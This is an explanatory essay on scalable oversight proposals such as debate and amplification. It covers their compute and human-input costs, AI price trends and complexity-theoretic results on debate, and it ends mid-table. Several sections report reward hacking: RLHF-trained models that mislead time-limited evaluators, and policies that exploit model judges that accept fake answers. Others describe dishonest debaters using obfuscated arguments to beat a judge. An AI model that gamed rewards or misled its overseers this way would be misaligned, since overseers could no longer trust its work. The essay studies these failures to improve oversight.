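# Alignment proposals once too expensive to use, and which of them more compute and better models make practical

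## The oversight problem and four reasons a proposal can be impractical

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Much of it concerns supervision. Developers train a model by scoring its work, and this is reliable as long as the scorer can tell good work from bad. A model that writes proofs, large programs or research reports can produce work its scorer can't judge reliably, and a high score is then weak evidence that the work is good. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer correctly judge or train a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight, and in 2022 Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at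 most of the skills a task requires.

Several of the best-known alignment proposals date from 2018, when they looked expensive or required abilities that models lacked. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using one of them in production. Computing has since become cheaper and models far more capable, but whether that makes each proposal usable depends on why it was impractical.

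### How a judge trains a policy

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a neural network learns broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Developers then refine the model in post-training, largely by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, produces an answer. A judge or a scoring rule turns the answer into a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. For arithmetic or code, the scoring rule can be a program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs a set of tests. For much other work no such program exists, and the reward depends on a judge, which is either a person or another, usually weaker, model.

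People are too slow to score every answer in a training run. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect a limited set of human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and train the policy on those predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards that are easy to confuse in this setup. The true reward is whether the answer is correct, as judged by experts with no time limit. The human reward is whether an evaluator with limited time approves the answer. The training reward is the second model's prediction of the human reward, and it is the only one of the three used to train the policy.

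### Reward hacking

Reward hacking can occur when the training reward doesn't fully measure what people want. A policy then raises its reward by exploiting errors in the judge or the scoring rule instead of doing the task better. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a simulated boat circled endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished its race. In another, a digital claw hovered in front of a ball it was supposed to grasp, which looked like a grasp to the human observer. Nobody programmed these behaviors, and they require no intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a surge of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned such creatures tended to get a higher reward in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI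 audited, and the habit then spread to answers given without that personality.

Fitting the imitation judge more carefully has limited benefit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers fit the reward model on one distribution of answers, but training then moves the policy toward different answers, on which the reward model may be inaccurate even if it predicted well on the original ones.

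Errors that the judge cannot see are a more serious problem than goblins, which are easy to spot. Wen and colleagues tested for such errors by training one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, both with ordinary RLHF. They then showed outputs from before and after the training to paid evaluators, who had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points and approval of the answers by 6.0 or 9.4, depending on the reward model, while correctness hardly changed. Evaluators accepted 29.6% of wrong programs before the training and 47.9% after it. On the passages, with one of the reward models, their error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. Short deadlines explain part of this, since evaluators already erred on 42.9% of these answers before the training, but they don't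 explain the increase, because the deadlines stayed the same. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the model improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

Developers can replace the hurried person with a model judge, but the model makes errors too. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small policy on maths problems with a model judge as the only source of reward. One of their judges accepts a lone opening brace as a correct solution to 63% of problems. Whether the policy learns to exploit such a flaw depends on how often it produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The original policy produced such degenerate answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and it did not learn to exploit any of them until Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to its earlier training data.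 It then learned to exploit them in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none on easy ones.

The difference comes from how the training algorithm calculates reinforcement. It compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If six of the eight pass, each is reinforced with a weight of about 0.5, but if only one passes, its weight is about 2.5. On a hard problem, the only answer that passes may well be the fake one.

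A judge's errors can also affect far more answers than the ones it scored. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used a strict model judge to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. Using a majority vote of five judges caused much the same loss, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers.

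In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues that a good judge of a model's work must be scalable enough to score a whole training run, faithful to what people want, and robust when a model is trained against it. Software tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what people want. Model judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited, and expert review is faithful and robust but cannot scale. The team cut the share of tasks that its model solved by cheating from 28.57% to 0.56% by filtering out badly specified coding tasks and monitoring for known tricks. It still expects any fixed judge to become inadequate as models get stronger, so developers must keep rebuilding the judge.

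On some tasks, developers cannot even tell whether the judge is right. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement errs systematically. One of their examples is deciding how much a set of experiments proves about a model's safety. Training a model on approval for such tasks concentrates its mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues say developers can either train on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, or improve the training signal through scalable oversight.

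### Five families of proposals

Debate and amplification are meant to make the judge's job easier. In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into pieces, a step called decomposition, and giving the pieces to copies of a model. Developers then train the model to match the combined answer and repeat the process with the improved copies.

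Exhaustive verification aims at certainty by checking every situation a system may meet, rather than the sample that ordinary testing covers. One way to do this is to run through every possible input. The other is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program or network meets a stated property. Someone still has to write an exact statement of that property, called the specification.

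Developers can use simulation to run an AI system through many imitation deployments and look for bad behaviour before any real user encounters it. They can also simulate the people whose judgement is scarce.

A system that reasons explicitly about uncertain goals would keep several hypotheses about what people want, rather than maximise one fixed reward. It would assign each hypothesis a probability and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. When the hypotheses disagree about a risky action, it would ask or hold back. A full implementation would have to evaluate every action under every hypothesis.

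### Hubinger's four criteria

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) is an early systematic comparison of alignment proposals. It covers several versions of amplification, a version of debate and some less closely related proposals, and applies four criteria to each.

Outer alignment concerns whether people would like the result if training succeeded completely and the model really pursued the goal that developers set. Inner alignment concerns whether training will produce such a model, rather than one that has learned some other goal and perhaps hides it. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing the whole lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger insisted on testing both alignment and competitiveness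 because doing nothing is quite safe but helps nobody.

The two alignment criteria concern the idea itself and would matter even if computers were free. Training competitiveness concerns a method's cost relative to what competitors spend. Performance competitiveness is harder to classify, because a method can be cheap and still fail it. For example, Hubinger feared that training AI only on science, engineering and mathematics might produce a system too narrow for most uses.

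In assessing debate, for example, he thought it a very open question for outer alignment whether honesty is the winning strategy, since a complicated argument may be hard to defend even if it is true. For inner alignment, his version gave each debater tools for inspecting the other's internal workings, so that it could show the judge any deception it found. But training a model to catch deception seems to require deceptive models to practise on, which the proposal was meant to avoid producing. On training cost, debate resembled the self-play that had mastered Go and StarCraft, but it also needed a human to decide who won. Debate looked stronger on performance because of a theoretical result about how difficult a question it can settle.

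Most of the overview's assessments are conditional in this way. That was reasonable in 2020, when Hubinger could cite GPT-2 as a successful predictive model and experiments on most of the proposals weren't feasible. But the criteria are too coarse to show what has changed since, because training competitiveness covers both obstacles that cheaper chips remove and obstacles that they don't.

### Four limits

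We can sort the obstacles by what would remove them. A proposal meets a compute limit if it would work with today's models but needs too much computation. For example, testing a small network on every possible input, at a billion inputs per second, takes about four seconds if the input is 32 bits long but about 585 years if it is 64 bits long.

A proposal has a capability limit when it needs models that are better than the available ones at some step, such as arguing, splitting tasks or proving theorems. Hubinger's debaters, for example, had to inspect each other's internals and explain their findings to a human judge. If both debaters had been GPT-2, more processors would mostly have produced longer incoherent text.

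A method faces a human-input limit when it needs more or better human judgments than people can supply. One training run like Lyu and colleagues' involves 76,800 verdicts, for a policy that is tiny by current standards. At the three minutes per answer that Wen and colleagues allowed, one person would need 3,840 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to give those verdicts. The error rates above suggest that the verdicts would also be unreliable.

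The remaining reason is a conceptual limit, meaning that the method would fail, or would not give safety, even with unlimited computation and ideal models. Bowkis and colleagues make this kind of argument about methods that split a safety assessment into parts. They argue that existing methods have no satisfactory rule for combining evidence with shared weaknesses, and more computation does not provide one. For example, ten papers that all rest on the same unproven assumption are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings, even if each paper is sound as far as it goes and together they look overwhelming.

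A proposal can face several limits at once, and removing one may only expose the next. Debate was already an example in 2020. The obvious remedy for the shortage of human verdicts is to train a model to predict the judge's decisions and have it judge as many debates as training needs. Hubinger mentioned this remedy and warned that it could create new safety problems. The debaters would learn to win before an imitation judge, so training could reinforce arguments that exploit its errors, much as it reinforced the empty brace. A more capable imitation would make fewer errors, so the limit would become the quality of models rather than the supply of people. Even with a perfect imitation, it would remain uncertain whether the honest debater wins before the real judge.

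## How a proposal's cost grows and how fast compute becomes cheaper

Compute is the easiest of the four limits to forecast, because economists can measure how fast its price falls. The forecast also depends on how a method's cost grows with the size of the task. Some methods cost a fixed multiple of the ordinary price, and a few years of cheaper chips and better software make them affordable. Others become so expensive on moderately large tasks that no plausible fall in price would make them practical.

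### Constant, polynomial and exponential growth

A method's overhead is the cost of using it on a task divided by the cost of doing the same task without it. If two copies of a model argue about an answer and a third judges them, the overhead might be three or four, whether the question is short or long. A constant overhead like this can be large, but it doesn't increase as tasks grow.

Other methods compare the parts of a task with each other. Checking every pair of claims in a report for contradictions takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 claims and 499,500 for 1,000, so a report ten times longer needs about a hundred times as much compute. Growth is polynomial when the compute needed stays below some fixed power of the task's size, here the square.

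Exponential growth multiplies the compute a proposal needs each time the task gets one unit larger. Testing a plan under every combination of ten yes-or-no assumptions takes 1,024 tests. With twenty assumptions it takes about a million, and with a hundred about 10^30. The compute needed to check every possible input to a neural network also grows exponentially with the size of the input.

If the price of computation falls tenfold, a method with constant overhead becomes ten times cheaper on tasks of every size. For the same money, the pairwise check can handle reports about 3.2 times longer, but the test of combinations can cover only three more assumptions.

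### The waiting time

Suppose a method costs K times more than its users can pay, and the cost of the computation it needs falls by a factor of g each year. After t years the cost has fallen by a factor of g^t, and the method becomes affordable when g^t equals K. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time:

t = ln(K) / ln(g)

For a method that is 1,000 times too expensive, the wait is 6.3 years if g is 3 and three years if g is 10. The wait grows with the logarithm of the constant factor, so a method that is a million times too expensive takes only twice as long.

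Falling compute prices help far less when a method's cost grows exponentially. A greyscale image of 2,076 pixels, smaller than an app icon on a phone, has about 10^5000 possible versions. If a method must go through all of them, K is about 10^5000. The wait is then about 10,500 years if the price falls threefold each year (g = 3), and 5,000 years even if it falls tenfold. Bigger budgets hardly shorten it. If spending grew 3.5-fold each year on top of the tenfold price fall, g would in effect be 35 and the wait would still exceed 3,200 years. A budget of one billion dollars growing 3.5-fold each year would exceed the output of the whole world economy within ten years.

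### The price of a question tree

Decomposition can behave like either kind of method. Suppose a person splits a question into ten subquestions, splits each of those into ten more, and so on for four levels below the original question. The resulting tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 nodes. If a model reads and writes 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at each node, the whole tree takes about 22.2 million tokens.

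OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, according to Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). At that price the tree costs $1,333. Anthropic launched its mid-priced model, Claude Sonnet 5, at $2 per million input tokens in June 2026 and later cancelled a planned rise to $3, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. At $2 the tree costs $44. A real bill would be somewhat higher, since companies usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads.

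Adding one more level brings the tree to 111,111 nodes, which cost $13,333 at the 2020 price and $444 at the 2026 price. The price fell 30-fold in about six years, so the same budget pays for one extra level but not two. Even at $0.10 per million tokens, which Du gives as the price of Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash, the original $1,333 would buy only two extra levels. With ten subquestions per node and a price that falls g-fold each year, each further level requires waiting ln(10)/ln(g) years, which is one year if g is 10 and 2.1 years if g is 3.

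How serious this problem is depends on how the number of levels grows with the task. Suppose the task is to search a 10,000-page archive for a fact. If each level splits its portion into tenths, four levels are enough to reach single pages, and an archive ten times larger needs only one more. The computation needed then grows in proportion to the archive, which is the best one could hope for. But in a game such as chess, looking one move further ahead adds a level, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of moves.

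The price comparison also leaves out quality. GPT-3 would have answered many of the subquestions badly, so a tree of its answers would have been of limited use at any price. To estimate g properly, we need to compare the cost of reaching the same performance in different years.

### How fast prices are falling

Several groups have measured how fast AI gets cheaper by finding the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score at each date. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year on average across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

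The rate varies with the task and with how long ago a score was first reached. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold in games. The cost of achieving a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when the score is first reached but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The waiting-time formula assumes a constant g, so using the early rate underestimates the wait.

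*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by roughly 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score chosen. The estimates differ partly because *The Price of Progress* used the price of a whole benchmark run instead of a single token, and newer models often write far more tokens per question. Its best estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, was 4.7-fold a year, but this was based on so few models that the data are compatible with no fall at all. The paper attributes about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

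Better algorithms lower the cost in several ways. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) explains that developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, and can train models to reach an answer in fewer steps. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell roughly threefold. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so benchmark results would overstate how fast the cost is falling.

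*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives reasons for more caution. Posted prices for the same models fell only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026, while prices adjusted for quality roughly halved. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The quality adjustment also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the yearly rate of decline by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the measured fall.

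These estimates imply very different waits for a method that is 1,000 times too expensive:

| Quantity | Yearly fall in cost (g) | Years until 1,000 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Computation on AI chips (Epoch AI) | 1.49 | 17.3 |
| Quality-adjusted price of AI services (Zhu) | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Fixed score on GPQA Diamond (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Fixed score on competition mathematics (Gundlach and colleagues) | 11.7 | 2.8 |
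| Fixed score, average of five benchmarks (Roodman and Bye) | 13 | 2.7 |

Which row applies depends on what a method uses its computation for. A question tree can use whichever model answers the subquestions most cheaply, so it benefits from the fast fall in the price of a fixed level of performance, and values of g between 3 and 10 seem reasonable for planning. A program that runs a fixed network on every possible input gains nothing from better language models, so its cost falls mostly as chips get cheaper.

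A debate between copies of the newest model may not get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because such models are larger and reason for longer. Du found little steady decline in the token prices of flagship models, while prices for the cheapest group of models halved about every 1.1 years.

### Training compute

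Developers have increased training computation much faster than chips have become cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives about 5.2, close to the 5-fold growth in computation, so bigger budgets account for most of that growth. A proposal that needs a thousand times more training computation than today's largest runs would therefore depend mainly on someone being willing to pay for it.

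Growth in training compute may also slow. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the increase since 2018, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, developers will reach that length around 2027 and would then need more chips to keep up the pace. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is still rising about 2.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

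### Absolute cost and relative overhead

Cheaper computation lowers the cost of the question tree and the cost of a direct answer by the same factor. A 2,000-token answer cost 12 cents at the 2020 price and 0.4 cents at the 2026 price, and the tree cost 11,111 times as much in both years. A developer who can now afford $44 per question can use the tree, but a competitor with the same $44 can give a model thousands of attempts or use a much larger model.

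This matters most in training, where a developer needs many verdicts. If each of the 76,800 verdicts in a training run like Lyu and colleagues' required its own tree, they would cost about $3.4 million at the 2026 price, compared with $307 for single answers.

To apply Hubinger's criterion of training competitiveness, we can use the waiting-time formula to estimate how much of its lead a developer gives up. Let K be the factor by which a method multiplies the cost of the entire training run, and g the factor by which training computation grows each year. With g = 5, a developer whose method doubles the cost of training falls about five months behind a rival with the same budget. The delay is about 17 months if the method multiplies the cost by ten, and about three weeks if it adds 10%. Faster growth shortens the delay, but the method still needs K times as much computation.

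Developers have to change the method to lower the overhead itself. They can check only a sample of the work, such as by building the tree for one question in a hundred, chosen at random. This brings the average overhead down from 11,111 to about 112, but leaves the other 99 answers unchecked. They can also use cheaper models for the easy parts. If a model that costs $0.10 per million tokens can handle the 10,000 subquestions at the bottom, the tree costs $6.44 instead of $44, and the overhead falls to about 1,600.

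Another way is to do the extra computation only during training. A company can spread the cost of training over all later uses of a model, as Epoch AI notes, but it has to pay for the computation of every answer. Amplification avoids repeating the extra computation by training the model to give the combined answer directly. If the training succeeds, each question takes only the computation of one answer, and the tree is needed only to produce training data.

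### What ideal models could do

Amplification and debate are both meant to settle questions that would take far too long to work through in full. Complexity theory describes how hard those questions can be by sorting problems into classes based on how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size.

The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, such as sorting a list. NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is hard, as with a large sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a program can determine whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves by trying every line of play and reusing the same memory for each. EXP contains the problems that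 a program can solve in exponential time. Each class includes the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P, but they don't know whether NP or even PSPACE is larger than P.

Alignment researchers apply these classes to oversight by replacing the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time program and assuming that training produces ideal models. A proposal reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the judge has a strategy that makes the ideal model answer correctly.

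By this standard, debate reaches PSPACE. A debate is like a single game between two perfect players. The judge sees only one line of play and checks who won, but can trust the result because a player with a winning strategy would have used it. In the question tree, the debaters would follow one path, picking a subquestion they disagree on at each level, so the judge would look at five nodes instead of 11,111.

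In 2020 researchers extended the comparison to other proposals and showed that amplification also reaches PSPACE. In the proof, the person receives the contents of a computer's memory partway through a long calculation. The person works out one step by hand, asks the model for the final result from the new state, and copies its answer. If the model is right about states one step from the end, the person will be right about states two steps from the end, and so on back to the start. The memory must be small enough for the person to read, which limits the method to PSPACE.

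A second proof later that year removed this restriction. In it, the person asks what a single memory cell contains at a particular step instead of copying the whole memory. The answer depends on only a few facts about the previous step. The question stays short even if the calculation is very long, since the step number 10^5000 has only 5,001 digits. With this strategy, amplification reaches EXP. So does market making, a related proposal in which one model tries to change another's prediction of the human's verdict. If questions may also contain references to texts too long for the person to read, amplification reaches every problem a computer can solve in finite time.

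These proofs assume an ideal model whose answers agree with a calculation of up to exponentially many steps, but they don't show how to train one with a realistic amount of compute. If no machine can solve the hardest of these problems with a practical amount of compute, developers can't build the ideal model, and a safety argument that relies on its behaviour doesn't cover the models they do build. The proofs also idealise the judge by treating every problem in P as one the judge can solve, though no person could multiply a trillion numbers.

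The results still have some value as a test for conceptual limits, and the mechanism in the debate proof, which narrows a dispute to one checkable point, might also work with imperfect debaters. But much of debate's advantage depends on perfect play. Without relying on perfect play, the judge can verify answers to problems in NP rather than PSPACE.

The amplification proofs are similarly sensitive to mistakes, because each answer relies on earlier ones. Suppose a trained model answers each node of the question tree correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors. On average, it will get about 11 of the 11,111 nodes wrong, and the chance that it makes no mistakes is about 1 in 67,000. A decomposition that uses a trained model therefore needs some way to notice or tolerate errors.

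## Debate in theory: what the rules guarantee and at what cost

The proof that debate can answer any question in PSPACE assumes perfect players. Since 2018, theorists have looked for rules that let an honest debater win with limited computing power, and have worked out how much computation and human judgment those rules require.

### The 2018 game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, then they take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge decides which debater gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training makes each debater better at winning. After training, users can take the answer without running the debate.

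In one of the paper's examples, two debaters argue about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would pick Bob. Alice then objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because by switching she admits that Bali beats Alaska.

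In the PSPACE proof, the judge is a polynomial-time program H. H can solve problems in P by itself, and problems in NP if Alice gives it a solution x to check. If Bob may then reply with y, Alice wins only if she has an x that H accepts for every possible y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all", and formulas with a polynomial number of them cover all of PSPACE.

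Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many lie in each half. If she truthfully puts four below 8, she must claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two (11 and 13). Bob points to that half. Alice now claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second range, which contains only 13. After two more rounds she claims that 15 is prime, and the judge divides it by 3. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

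Narrowing sixteen numbers down to one takes four halvings. Doing the same for all the numbers of up to 100 bits, about 10^30 of them, takes only 100 halvings, and the judge still tests a single number. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie. For 100-bit numbers, working that out would take him roughly 10^15 steps with the fastest counting method the paper cites. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation. Irving and colleagues left it to experiments to determine whether lying is harder than refuting a lie for real models.

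### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many bits a judge must read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. In its method, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the calculation consists of s elementary logic operations, the judge reads log₂(s) bits for Bob's pointer and three more to check the step.

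The same method works on the judge's reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice also writes out how the judge should get from the transcript to a verdict, and Bob may challenge one step. The judge then needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This is close to the minimum. A judge who reads k bits can take account of at most about 2^k places in the material, so if the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge has to read at least about log₂(n) bits.

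For a million-bit question, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the minimum number of bits the judge must read at around 20. The number their method needs depends on the length of the judge's reasoning. If writing it out takes a trillion logic operations, the method needs 43 bits. The researchers leave open whether so few would be enough if the debaters have limited computing power. In theory, then, the judge's reading time is a small problem compared with Bob's task of finding the faulty step.

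### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 researchers tried debate with people as both debaters and judges, and dishonest debaters found ways to cheat. One was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The researchers responded by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem they could not fix, the obfuscated argument. This is a long, false argument whose flaw neither the judge nor an honest opponent can find with reasonable effort.

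In the simplest example, Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues that no factor lies below X and none lies above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, because fast tests can prove that a number is composite without finding its factors. But he can't tell which one is false without knowing where the factors are. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose and makes the same argument again. His chance of ending up at a factor is less than one in 10^300, so Alice nearly always ends up defending a true statement.

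Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble in practice, since Bob might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried about physics problems, where, as far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every question they had studied. The debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. After many steps, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer.

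Long honest arguments look much like dishonest ones, so the judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long. In one honest physics argument, the debaters had made around 30 claims after expanding less than half of the tree. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can also say what Bob said about RSA-2048, that there must be an error somewhere but it is hard to find.

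This looked like a conceptual limit because better models don't obviously help. A more capable Bob can factor larger numbers, but an equally capable Alice can choose larger ones. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can settle only questions whose full argument they could write out and check. The judge could trust an argument if it was short enough to write out and check in full, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. The later repairs build on these two exceptions.

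### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts with arguments short enough to write out. Alice writes down every step, Bob names one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't invent harder subquestions because she has already written out her whole argument. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T to beat a liar with unlimited computation, which is only slightly more than doing the task. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

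The basic version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question, while a second version allows their answers to vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study has this flaw, say three in four. If Bob disputes her estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree about the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

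Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long argument. The guarantee therefore depends on a number K, which limits how far the conclusion can move when the human judgments all shift slightly. The number of judgments needed grows with K², so the method saves none once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps. Even when K is 1, the published rules require about 20 million samples of the one disputed judgment. A constant number of judgments can therefore still be large, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this number a lot.

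The main limitation is that Alice must produce an argument that people could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far longer than the model's own reasoning. If its length grows with the square of the reasoning's length, a million steps of reasoning would require a trillion steps of argument. The debaters would then have to explore only part of a tree of subquestions, which would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

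### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tree but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to settle directly. If Alice named the direction of Bob's error correctly, her reward is proportional to the size of the error. Bob loses whatever she gains.

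Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice would usually have won the original game with this argument, but here she gains almost nothing from it.

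The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win. If her argument needs many subclaims to all be true, Bob can defeat it by casting a little doubt on each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee her a win only if her argument is stable. They measure stability with a number ρ, defined so that if each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An honest Alice can lose with a correct but unstable argument, so the rules reject some true claims to keep out false ones.

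The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ each round, so that Alice can recover earlier losses when a person finally judges. If the argument is stable and she knows the answers to all her subclaims, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) over d levels, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/256 of the largest reward at stake in the final round, which may be a weak training signal.

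Some Bob can always keep a dishonest Alice's average reward close to what her correct answers earn. He needs more computation than she does, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims she makes at a time. This term is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10^89 for 99, so the method is practical only if each step has very few subclaims. Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so he has to adapt whenever training changes hers.

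An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as authors.

### Debate based on block sensitivity

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed simpler rules for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed beforehand how the subclaims determine the conclusion. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is, using fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ. If the fragility exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

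For example, suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a statistical assumption, and marks 66 of them as supporting it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of her 66 marks are false. Checking one marked paper at random therefore has at least a 17/66 chance, just over 1/4, of exposing a false mark, which corresponds to a ρ of 4.

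If Alice marks only 50 papers, a single false mark is enough to overturn the majority. A random check would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. Under the new rules, he can instead show that the argument is too fragile. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since an argument built on fuzzy human judgments shouldn't depend on every judgment being right.

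Over d levels, each run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, while the full tree has 99³ = 970,299 questions at the bottom. Running the debate 64 times catches the lie with a probability of about 63%, and 293 runs raise this to 99%. The cost rises quickly as the majority gets narrower:

| Alice's argument at each step | Fewest false marks that would make her wrong | ρ, rounded up | ρ³ |
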